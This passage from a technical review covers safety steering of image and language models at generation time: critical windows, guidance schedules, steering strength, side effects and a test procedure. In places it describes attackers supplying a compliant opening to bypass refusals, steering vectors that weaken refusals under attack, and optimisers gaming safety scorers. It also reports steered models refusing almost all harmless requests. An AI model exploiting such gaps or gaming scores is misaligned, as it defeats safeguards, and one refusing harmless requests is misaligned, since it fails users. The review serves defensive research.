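times its distance. This rate is negative until the noise share falls to 62% and positive afterwards, so the sampler first squeezes the states together and then pulls them apart. For samples that the noise-free sampler will carry to +1, the average distance from the line is 0.80 at the start, 0.58 at 55% noise and 0.80 again at 20% noise. The push that changes the outcome is therefore smallest near the middle of the run. (The earlier figure of 0.2 at 80% noise was the average position of all noisy copies of +1, including the 40% that noise had already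 carried across the line.)

Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, reviews a theory that explains this change. Suppose the data consist of two points at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ blurs them. The log-density halfway between them has the curvature

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^4} .$$

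When $\sigma$ is larger than $\mu$, this is negative and the density has a single peak in the middle. When $\sigma$ falls below $\mu$, the peak splits in two and each sample has to move towards one of them. If the points are ten times as far apart, the peak splits at a noise level ten times as high. So large differences, such as those in the subject of a picture, tend to settle earlier than small ones, such as those in the colour of an animal's fur.

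A *critical window* is the short span of steps in which one such feature settles. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) proved that these windows exist for mixtures of many groups. They did so by analysing an experiment that an engineer can also run on a trained model: add noise to a finished sample, denoise it again and see which features survive. A picture of a brown cat will come back as a brown cat after a little noise and as almost anything after a lot. In between, there may be a range of noise levels at which it always comes back as a cat, but of any colour. This range begins where noise makes brown cats indistinguishable from other cats and ends where cats begin to overlap with other subjects.

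Both limits grow with the logarithm of the distance between the groups. If the noising process shrinks the signal by a factor of $e^{-t}$, groups ten times as far apart remain distinct about 2.3 time units longer. The theorem assumes that each basic group has a single, sufficiently sharp peak and that the network's score is perfect, so it cannot predict the window of a particular image model.

When the same experiment is run on the toy data set with a sampler that adds fresh noise, a sample at +1 returns to +1 in 53% of runs after noising to 80% noise, 78% after noising to 50%, and over 98% after noising to 30%. Chance would give 50%, so the outcome is mostly determined between 80% and 30% noise.

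For safety, the order of the windows determines how late a controller can conveniently act. A controller that has to keep a weapon out of a picture needs to act before the subject settles, but one that only has to remove a logo can wait, unless the logo depends on an object that settled earlier.

### Guidance in short pulses

The existence of a window doesn't prove that acting inside it works best, so Ambrogioni tested this with short pulses of classifier-free guidance on EDM2, a model that generated 64 × 64-pixel images of ImageNet classes. To estimate the critical noise level, the program slightly perturbed partly denoised images with smooth waves of brightness and measured how the sampler responded. It selected the level at which resistance to broad waves was weakest compared with finer ones.

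The program then applied strong guidance either around this level or around a random one, and generated 40 images per condition for each of ten classes. For almost all classes, a separate classifier matched images to the intended class better when the guidance was applied around this level. The paper shows the sizes of these improvements only in a plot and gives no average.

Ambrogioni warns that pulses of equal width may deliver different amounts of guidance, because they can contain different numbers of sampling steps. The difference could be large here, because the random levels came from a uniform draw between 0.002 and 80. Seven in eight were therefore above 10, a range that the sampler crosses in the first third of its steps. With 64 steps, as in a related analysis in the paper, a pulse one unit wide would contain six or seven steps around a noise level of 1, but usually none around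 40. Some random pulses may therefore have applied little or no guidance. The experiment is weak evidence that the estimated level is special, and it doesn't show that this level is the best.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, look for sensitive steps in a different way. At low noise, a denoiser moves each state roughly towards the nearest clean image. Where two clean images are equally near, which they call a *projection caustic*, a small nudge can change the direction of movement. For two equally common images at squared distances $S_1$ and $S_2$, the weight of the first is

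$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(S_1 - S_2)/2\sigma^2}} .$$

If the squared distances to two images are 1.0 and 1.2, the nearer image has a weight of 52% at $\sigma = 1$ and 92% at $\sigma = 0.2$. As the noise decreases, the region where the two weights are close narrows, and the switch from one image to the other becomes sharper. The detector nudges the state and measures how much the denoising direction turns.

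They tested the detector on a model of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier guiding samples towards airplanes. Diffusion time ran from about 1,000 down to 0 in 250 steps. The table shows results from 25 images per condition at the lowest guidance strength.

| Diffusion time with guidance | Guided steps | Images classified as airplanes | Seconds per image |
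|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 3.9 |
| All | 250 | 100% | 8.8 |
| 70 to 30, which the detector selected | 10 | 96% | 4.0 |
| 220 to 180, for comparison | 11 | 4% | 4.1 |

Guiding ten steps in the selected window did almost as well as guiding 250, while guiding eleven steps in the other window achieved nothing. This comparison is more convincing than the pulse experiment because the two windows had nearly the same number of guided steps. But it covers only one alternative window, and the number of steps doesn't measure the total size of the pushes.

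The successful window came late, with 3 to 7% of the diffusion time left, yet random disturbances to the same model had the largest effects early on. When Sakamoto and Sakamoto added noise during the first 15 steps, the finished images differed from the originals by an average distance of 36, compared with 3.3 for noise added during the last ten steps. Part of this difference arose because the added noise was proportional to the current noise level, which made early disturbances larger.

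The two results are compatible because a random disturbance only requires that the final picture be sensitive to changes at that step, while guidance also requires a classifier that can identify which direction leads to an airplane. However, late guidance can change fine details that sway a classifier without making the picture look like an airplane to a person, so counting successes with a classifier may overstate how well late guidance works.

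With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, the steps most sensitive to noise depended on how the change in the image was measured. In a test with one prompt, noise in the first two steps mainly rearranged the scene, while noise in a late pair of steps changed its appearance. The early noise changed the finished pixels about five times as much as the late noise (a distance of 208 against 40). On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, the late noise had slightly more effect than the early noise (0.196 against 0.187), and noise in a pair of steps in between had much less (0.070).

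Sakamoto and Sakamoto also switched prompts partway through generation, at a moment chosen with the detector. When the first prompt described a golden retriever and the second a volcanic eruption, the picture still showed a dog but gained lava-like elements. With the prompts reversed, the picture showed a volcano with dog-like features. Replacing a harmful prompt with a harmless one halfway through may likewise leave the harmful subject in place and only add harmless details.

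A trigger can also depend on the sample's current state instead of the step number. In a two-dimensional toy set shaped like a cross, 52% of unsteered samples ended on the vertical bar. Pushing sideways at all 200 steps raised this to 96%. Pushing only when a sample came near the region where its outcome was still undecided took 66 steps on average, about a third as many, and raised the share to 86%, about three-quarters of the full increase.

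### Schedules for guidance

Restricting guidance to part of the run was already known. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance was harmful at high noise levels, helpful at intermediate levels and largely unnecessary at low levels. Applying it only at intermediate levels improved the best FID on 512-pixel ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40 and required fewer network evaluations.

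*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains why constant strong guidance reduces variety. Early in the run, strong guidance speeds up movement towards the average of all the images that fit the prompt, so the model produces fewer kinds of image. Towards the end, it makes the images of each kind more alike. In the paper's experiments, a schedule that changed the guidance strength over time improved both quality and diversity. A safety method with the same early effect could make harmless pictures more uniform, even if each one were still safe and realistic.

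Instead of skipping the high-noise steps, a method can use a different correction there. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, combine two corrections that they compute from example images before generation begins. At high noise, their method compares two simple predictions of the finished picture, one based on the target class and the other on all the images. Each prediction starts from the average picture and restores the main directions of variation, shrunk by

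$$\frac{\nu}{\nu + \sigma^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the variance along a direction. For $\nu = 4$, this factor is 4% at $\sigma = 10$ and 80% at $\sigma = 1$. At high noise, the correction is therefore close to the difference between two average pictures, which doesn't depend on interpreting the noisy sample. At lower noise, the method adds a steering vector to the network's activations.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where lower FID is better.

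| Method | Images in the target class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| High-noise correction alone, weaker | 62% | 99 |
| High-noise correction alone, stronger | 80% | 120 |
| Activation steering alone, at all steps | 94.8% | 40.3 |
| Both corrections, each in its own window | 96.6% | 41.4 |
| Classifier guidance at every step | 86.0% | 41.9 |

The high-noise correction alone could select a class, but it greatly reduced quality. Adding it to activation steering raised accuracy by less than two percentage points and slightly worsened FID. Most of the useful control came from activation steering, but activation steering was applied at all steps in that comparison, so the results can't isolate the benefit of applying it in the later window.

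Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to train a classifier on a network's activations. At high noise levels, activations from real photographs with added noise were almost useless for predicting the class, but activations from the sampler's own runs helped predict the class of the finished image. If a sampler adds no noise along the way, its starting noise determines the result, so its early states carry information that a noised photograph has lost. An early safety detector should therefore be trained on the model's own unfinished samples, labelled by their final outputs.

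### When a text changes course

In language models, deleting tokens from the end of a text is the counterpart of adding noise. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) uses this correspondence to extend the theory of critical windows to text. The theory covers any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information, and it needs no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution. The experiment then consists of cutting off the end of a reply, having the model write it again and checking whether the feature returns.

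Suppose an unsafe reply is 100 tokens long, and we rerun the model many times from different points in it. The completed reply is unsafe in 5% of runs that start from the prompt alone, 8% of runs that keep the first 40 tokens, 85% that keep 60 and 97% that keep 80. The risk rises mainly between tokens 40 and 60, so a correction has to act before or within that stretch. Rewriting only the last 20 tokens would rarely help.

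Li and colleagues found such windows in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters, on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The windows often coincided with mistakes in the models' reasoning. The researchers also cite an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude switched from writing code to browsing pictures of Yellowstone National Park. These examples suggest that a text can change course at any point, so a schedule that covers only the opening will miss some failures.

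The opening is still especially important for refusals. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed models' output mainly over the first few tokens. A model that begins by refusing usually keeps refusing, but it may continue a compliant opening supplied by an attacker. Suppose a model starts to comply in only 1% of its replies to harmful requests, and 95% of those replies turn out harmful. It then produces harmful text about 1% of the time, but an attacker who can write the opening raises that to 95%.

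One remedy is to train the model to recover after going wrong. Li and colleagues argue that training on corrections inside a critical window can teach this, which supports a training method that Qi and colleagues had proposed. Another remedy is to trigger the model's existing refusal training again later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* does this by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, which often brings back the refusal. The model can evidently still refuse after the opening, but it may need a new trigger.

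*Right Token, Right Time* found that activation steering produced more fluent text when it acted only on selected tokens. This may be partly because steering fewer tokens reduces the total amount of steering. The filters by Tran and colleagues and by Einbinder and colleagues act only when a learned safety score is too low, so their timing depends on the current state. The evidence for this kind of feedback is stronger than for any fixed set of token positions.

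### Leverage and foresight

Whether to act early or late also depends on how likely harm is in the first place. Suppose an early check on an image catches 70% of unsafe samples but also flags 30% of safe ones, and each correction takes one unit of energy. A late check catches 95% and flags 5% of safe samples, but each correction takes four units. If every correction works, 10,000 samples give these results:

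| Unsafe without control | Check | Samples repaired | Safe samples changed | Energy per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Early | 350 | 2,850 | 9.1 |
| 5% | Late | 475 | 475 | 8.0 |
| 50% | Early | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1.4 |
| 50% | Late | 4,750 | 250 | 4.2 |

On ordinary prompts, waiting is better on every count because most early corrections would go to safe samples. On dangerous prompts, early corrections take much less energy per repair, although the late check still finds more of the unsafe samples. If a prompt makes harm likely, the program can therefore start at high noise, using a correction that doesn't rely on the blurred clean-sample prediction. Otherwise, it can wait to start checking until the hazard's window approaches.

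Most of the correction should then happen inside the window, but checks should continue until the end for hazards that depend on detail. Starting late is reasonable only if the remaining steps can still produce a safe result with acceptable effort, and the one-number example showed that the effort needed can rise steeply. Giaretta and colleagues could steer robot plans in the second half of the run because they could state the limits exactly and the plans were still easy to change. Once a picture's subject has settled, it may be better to discard the sample and start again with new noise.

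A program that steers text can't wait as long to act, because a reader may already have seen the decisive token. It should check the score from the first token and hold back a short stretch of text, so that it can still replace words when the score falls. The value functions described earlier can signal a problem before the harmful words appear.

A fixed schedule also fails when generation starts partway through. Image-editing programs often add noise to a user's picture and denoise it from there, so the earliest steps never run. Similarly, an attacker can supply a compliant opening for a language model's reply, so the model never generates the first tokens. In both cases, the program should evaluate the starting state before choosing which steps to control.

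### Finding the window for one model and one hazard

An engineer can locate the window with a version of the experiments by Li and Chen and by Li and colleagues:

1. Collect finished outputs from the model that show the hazard, such as 100 pictures with visible weapons.
2. Add noise to each picture at ten levels, or cut each text at regular points, and let the model finish it again.
3. Record how often the hazard returns. The window lies where this share rises from the base model's usual rate to nearly 100%.
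4. Apply the planned correction in several windows of equal dose, and compare the finished outputs with those from no control and from control at every step.

With 100 samples per level, the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points. For images, ten evenly spaced levels take about as much computation as 500 full generations, since each rerun covers half the steps on average. For a single 500-token reply, cutting every 25 tokens and generating 100 continuations from each cut takes about half a million tokens. The image test also works with noise-free samplers, because each rerun starts with different added noise.

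The first three steps show when the hazard settles, but the fourth is needed to show when the available correction works. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, random noise had its largest effect early, but classifier guidance succeeded late. The corrections being compared should use the same number of corrected steps and the same total input energy, and a classifier or person not used in the correction should judge the final results.

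Each hazard needs its own test, because nudity, a copyrighted character and a line of hateful text in the background may become fixed at different noise levels. The engineer should record the window as a range of noise levels, not step numbers, and check it again whenever the sampler changes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the window from noise level 70 to 30 contained ten of 250 steps. With 25 evenly spaced steps it would contain one, and a four-step model might have none there.

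## Setting the strength and testing for damage

Every steering method has at least one number that sets how strongly it acts. These numbers have different units, so a guidance scale of 2 can't be compared directly with a setpoint of 2.

| Method | Setting | Stronger when | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control, token reweighting | Cost weight λ | Higher | Moderate values let some late harm through |
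| Guidance | Scale w | Further above 1 | Outputs lose variety |
| Fixed steering vector | Coefficient a | Larger | The effect also depends on the vector's length |
| Activation-LQR | Setpoint multiplier λ | Higher | Fluency and knowledge can suffer |
| Barrier filter | Rate α | Lower inside the safe set, higher outside | One value has opposite effects |
| Alarm or value filter | Threshold | Higher | Harmless outputs trigger it more often |
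| BRT-Align | Search radius R | Larger | Pushes can exceed the length of a normal activation |

### Putting the settings on one scale

One way to compare methods is by how far each has to depart from the base model for the same gain in safety. For text, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the KL divergence of a whole reply as the sum of the expected divergences at each token. To estimate it, a program generates replies with the steered model, runs the base model on the same text, and compares their next-token probabilities. In the earlier token-filter example, blocking a token with a probability of 60% adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, to the divergence.

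Suppose two methods both cut unsafe replies from 5% to 1%, one with a divergence of 2 nats per reply and the other with 8. The first uses 0.5 nats per percentage point of safety and the second uses 2. If $p$ is the unsafe share before steering and $q$ the share after, no method can achieve the cut with less than

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is 0.025 nats here. Both methods therefore spend nearly all their divergence on changes that safety did not require. The comparison is fair only at equal harm rates, because each further gain usually takes more divergence than the last.

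For image samplers that add noise at every step, the input energy gives the same measure. Noise-free samplers have no finite divergence, so a tester has to measure the damage another way, such as by the change in FID on harmless prompts.

### How damage grows with the strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse what a fixed steering vector does to a simplified language model. They measure damage by cross-entropy, which rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well. For small strengths $\alpha$,

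$$\text{increase in cross-entropy} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(M),$$

where $M$ measures how much more likely each token is in texts with the wanted trait than in texts without it. The variance is an average over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage.

The benefit grows more slowly than the divergence. Suppose a safe and an unsafe token are equally likely, and steering raises the safe token's score before the softmax by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the unsafe token's probability is 38% and the divergence is 0.03 nats. At $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 27% and the divergence is 0.11 nats. Doubling the strength nearly doubles the drop in probability from 50%, but nearly quadruples the divergence.

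At very large strengths, the vector overwhelms everything else in the activation. The model's predictions then no longer depend on the prompt, and the damage levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both patterns in tests on a range of real language models. The wanted trait mostly became more common along an S-shaped curve, but at some strengths the output became mostly punctuation and the trait disappeared.

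They suggest finding the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt, then choosing the setting below it that brings out the trait most without exceeding a fixed cross-entropy limit. Their theory assumes that each concept has its own set of tokens, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. It also covers only vectors that are applied to every text. A filter that leaves ordinary text unsteered can avoid much of this damage.

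Divergence can also be used to reject a strength that is too high. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) lowers the strength if the first steered prediction diverges from the original by 12 nats or more. It fits a straight line to the divergence at two strengths and retries at 80% of the strength where the line reaches 12. If the divergence is 8 nats at a strength of 10 and 14 at 20, the line reaches 12 at 16.7, so the retry uses 13. A limit of 12 nats for one token catches only severe disruption. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead estimates in advance how much a vector can change the output, and scales the vector to a KL limit.

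### Refusing harmless requests

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2-9B towards refusal on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. The table shows the results for a direction learned from safety refusals.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
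|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

Increasing the strength from 10 to 60 raised safety by five percentage points but made the model refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues' rule is to use the lowest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests and keeps false refusals below a limit. That rule would favour 10, but their main comparison for this model uses 100, at which it refused every harmless request.

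A sweep of steering strengths needs its own unsteered run as a baseline. When Joad and colleagues ran a Llama model at zero strength, it refused 26% of the harmless prompts, although the prompts had been selected so that it should refuse 50%. The apparent drop in false refusals from 50% to 25% at a strength of 10 may therefore not be an effect of steering.

They also tested ten other directions, learned from other kinds of refusal, such as declining a request with missing information. They describe the trade-off as nearly the same for all of them, but at a strength of 30, two directions that each made the model refuse 95% of harmful requests had false refusal rates of 38% and 65%.

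*AlphaSteer* (2025) tries to avoid the trade-off with a correction that leaves the activations of harmless prompts almost unchanged while moving those of malicious prompts towards refusal. In its tests, strengthening the defence left the model about as useful as before, while rival methods were less stable.

### Losing fluency, and weakening existing safeguards

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a range of steering strengths on Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing activations uniformly towards honesty or compassion raised cross-entropy further at high strengths, and a judge rated the text less coherent. Replies did not get longer, so checking their length would not have revealed the problem. Two methods that shifted the activations in a more controlled way did not show the same rise in cross-entropy.

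Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a vector for "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple attacks raised it to 80%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors for compliance reduced refusals of harmful requests, as did a vector for writing in the data format JSON, though by less.

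One proposed remedy is to remove the vector's component along the model's refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that this helped only a little, because several independent directions contribute to refusal. The paper's own method restored safety in seven attack scenarios on three models, with few additional false refusals.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering meant to reduce false refusals. The steered models largely kept their fluency, their MMLU and GSM8K scores, and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but their refusals collapsed under adversarial attack.

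### The same strength on three image models

Image steering has similar side effects. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) observed that linear activation steering often degrades images for harmless prompts, and they developed a conditional method to reduce this damage.

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, steer only when a check finds a problem. At each of 50 sampling steps, their program turns the clean-sample prediction into a picture and checks it with an existing model. One version uses CLIP to compare the picture with 17 words related to nudity and 100 ordinary categories. The other asks a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the picture contains nudity or sexual content. If the estimated probability $p$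 exceeds 0.5, the program adds fresh noise and pushes the sample away from the unwanted content. It multiplies the push by $10p$, which therefore lies between 5 and 10.

The table shows how often a separate detector found nudity in images generated from adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts, and the FID on 30,000 harmless captions. All steered results are for the CLIP version.

| Model | Unsafe images: no steering | Steered | FID: no steering | Steered |
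|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.2% | 15.5% | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63.9% | 13.7% | 29.0 | 56.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 71.9% | 4.2% | 25.6 | 35.3 |

On the oldest model, steering prevented most of the unsafe images with almost no loss of quality on harmless prompts. At the same strength, steering nearly doubled the FID of Stable Diffusion 3, which Tan and colleagues describe as slight degradation. Its score for how well pictures match their captions barely moved, from 32.0 to 31.3, so that score alone would not have revealed the damage. Tan and colleagues used one strength throughout, so their results can't show whether a weaker push would have protected the newer models with less damage.

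With the vision-language model as the judge, the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell further, to 11.5%, with an FID of 21.1. Time per image rose from 4.0 seconds without steering to 6.7 seconds with CLIP and 10.3 seconds with the vision-language model.

### ProSocialAlign

For text, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, combine two interventions with separate strengths. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, find the weights that changed most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. This edits the base model before generation begins. During generation, a second network then reweights each token:

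$$p_{\text{new}}(z) \propto p_{\text{edited}}(z)\; r(z)^{1/\beta},$$

where $r(z)$ is the probability that this network, trained to prefer empathetic, sensitive, non-judgmental, truthful and helpful replies, gives to token $z$. Suppose the edited model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the second network reverses them. With $1/\beta = 1$, both tokens end up at 50%. With $1/\beta = 2$, the second network's preference wins, 80% to 20%.

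On Mistral-7B, harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection succeeded 50% of the time when the prompt only described the desired qualities, 39% after the weight edit, and 31% with the full method. On another collection, HarmEval, the rates were 28%, 15% and 6%. Requests about malware and economic harm in HEx-PHI still succeeded 53% of the time. Llama 3 8B was already so safe that its HEx-PHI rate had little room to fall, and it went from 2.3% to 0.3%.

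Mistral's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 62.58% to 62.56%. This shows the model kept its knowledge, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether it lectures people who ask harmless questions.

The paper's main score comes from the same reward models that labelled the training data, so it partly measures how well the method learned to match those models' scoring. A human comparison is more independent. On 100 prompts, annotators preferred ProSocialAlign's reply 87% of the time, a simpler version's 10%, and the prompted model's 3%, with moderate inter-annotator agreement.

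### When an output satisfies only the score

An optimiser can raise a safety score by making outputs safer or by finding outputs that the scorer rates too highly. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful but score better than any safe output. If a program generates 16 outputs and keeps the best-scoring one, it returns a harmful output in 1.6% of runs. If it generates 1,000, it does so in 63% of runs.

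*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score harder must eventually make the results worse. It also gives a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding a strength that avoids this.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of scorers contains a clear example of a good score hiding a bad result. They steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sizes of the same vision-language model and measured FID on 1,000 harmless captions. (FID is higher on small samples, so these values are not comparable with those above.)

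| Parameters of the scorer | Unsafe images, average of four attack collections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.8% | 143.3 |
| 2 billion | 5.9% | 74.7 |
| 4 billion | 15.6% | 74.7 |
| 8 billion | 6.8% | 74.8 |

The smallest scorer did best on the safety measure but badly damaged harmless pictures, perhaps because it often misclassified them as unsafe. The safety measure alone can miss such damage because a nudity detector also passes pictures that are too distorted to show anything.

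The choice of judge can change the size of an improvement as well, as it did in the toxicity test of PID steering.

A divergence penalty limits exploitation by preventing outputs that are rare in the base model from becoming common. In the example with one misjudged output in 1,000, a controller would need a divergence of at least 2.8 nats to make such outputs half of what it produces. With a limit of 0.1 nats, their share could not exceed 4%. But most divergences in the mathematics experiments by Zhou and colleagues were well above 2.8 nats, which would leave ample room for exploitation. The penalty also does little when the base model already produces the misjudged outputs often.

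Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent scorers that each misjudge one output in 1,000 would both misjudge only one in a million. Real scorers often share training data and therefore mistakes, so the true rate may be much higher.

A held-out judge, which plays no part in steering or tuning, can reveal exploitation but not prevent it. If the steering score keeps improving as the strength rises while the held-out judge's rating stalls or falls, the strength is too high. The judge has to differ from the scorer in more than size. When Tan and colleagues tested whether steering kept celebrities out of pictures, they judged the results of CLIP steering with a smaller CLIP model, which may make the same mistakes. If a designer uses a judge to choose the strength, the final test needs a different judge.

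### False alarms add up over a long answer

A filter that wrongly fires on 1% of steps sounds accurate. But if its errors are independent, the chance that it leaves a harmless 500-token answer alone is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, so it touches 99.3% of such answers. For a false-alarm rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the share of harmless answers that it touches is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{500}.$$

To keep this share at 5%, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.0001, or one false alarm in 9,750 steps. An image sampler with 50 steps can stay at 5% with a higher rate, one false alarm in 975 steps. At a rate of 1% per step, the filter would act on 39% of harmless pictures.

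Checking less often also helps. With a check every 100 tokens, a rate of 1% per check affects only 4.9% of 500-token answers, but harm can go unnoticed for longer.

Real errors tend to cluster, because when the classifier misjudges a phrase, it usually does so for several tokens in a row. If false alarms always came in runs of 20 tokens, a rate of 1% of steps would mean an average of one run in every four answers, and the filter would affect about 22% of answers. The per-step rate therefore can't predict the effect on users, and a tester should count affected answers directly, as Einbinder and colleagues do.

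As with BRT-Align's alarms, most of the filter's interventions are mistakes when harm is rare, even if it intervenes on only 5% of harmless answers. If one answer in 1,000 would be harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, it makes 950 justified interventions and 49,950 unjustified ones in a million answers.

### A test procedure

1. Before testing, set limits for harm, false refusals, loss of quality and delay.
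2. Collect ordinary harmless prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, plainly harmful prompts, and hostile prompts that someone has optimised against the steered model.
3. Run three baselines on all of them: the unsteered model, the unsteered model with a short safety instruction, and a random direction of the same size at the same layers and steps.
4. Test the method at zero strength and at five or more increasing strengths, for example doubling each time.
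5. At each strength, measure harm with a judge that played no part in steering, along with false refusals, fluency or image quality, knowledge, and divergence from the base model. Have people read or view a sample.
6. Repeat the test with outputs as long as those that users will get, including conversations of several turns.
7. Record the median delay, the delay of the slowest 5% of outputs, and peak memory.
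8. Choose the lowest strength that meets every limit, then test it once on new prompts with a new judge.

The safety instruction is an important baseline because it takes almost no extra computation. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting at bringing out personality traits but was much worse at imitating public figures.

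The random direction tests whether the chosen direction matters, because any large enough push can reduce harmful replies by making the model incoherent. Joad and colleagues also use random directions as controls.

Detecting small differences in harm rates takes large samples. With 1,000 replies and a harm rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 4,700 replies per method. The slowest outputs need to be examined separately because they can be hidden in an average or dominate it, as they did in Cardei and colleagues' timing test.

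Common failures leave recognisable patterns in the results:

| Pattern in the results | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Harm falls while perplexity or FID rises sharply | The push is too strong |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together | The method makes the model refuse in general |
| The steering score improves but the held-out judge's rating does not | The method exploits the score |
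| A random direction reduces harm just as much | The gain comes from general disruption |
| A safety instruction works just as well | Steering adds complexity without a benefit |
| Plainly harmful requests fail but hostile prompts succeed | The protection covers only familiar wording |
| Short outputs are safe but long ones are not | The correction fades, or later text escapes it |
| Harmless outputs change often, although few steps raise an alarm | False alarms accumulate |
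| One setting works on one model and damages another | The strength needs rescaling for each model |
| Harm stays the same at every strength | The direction, layer or timing is wrong |
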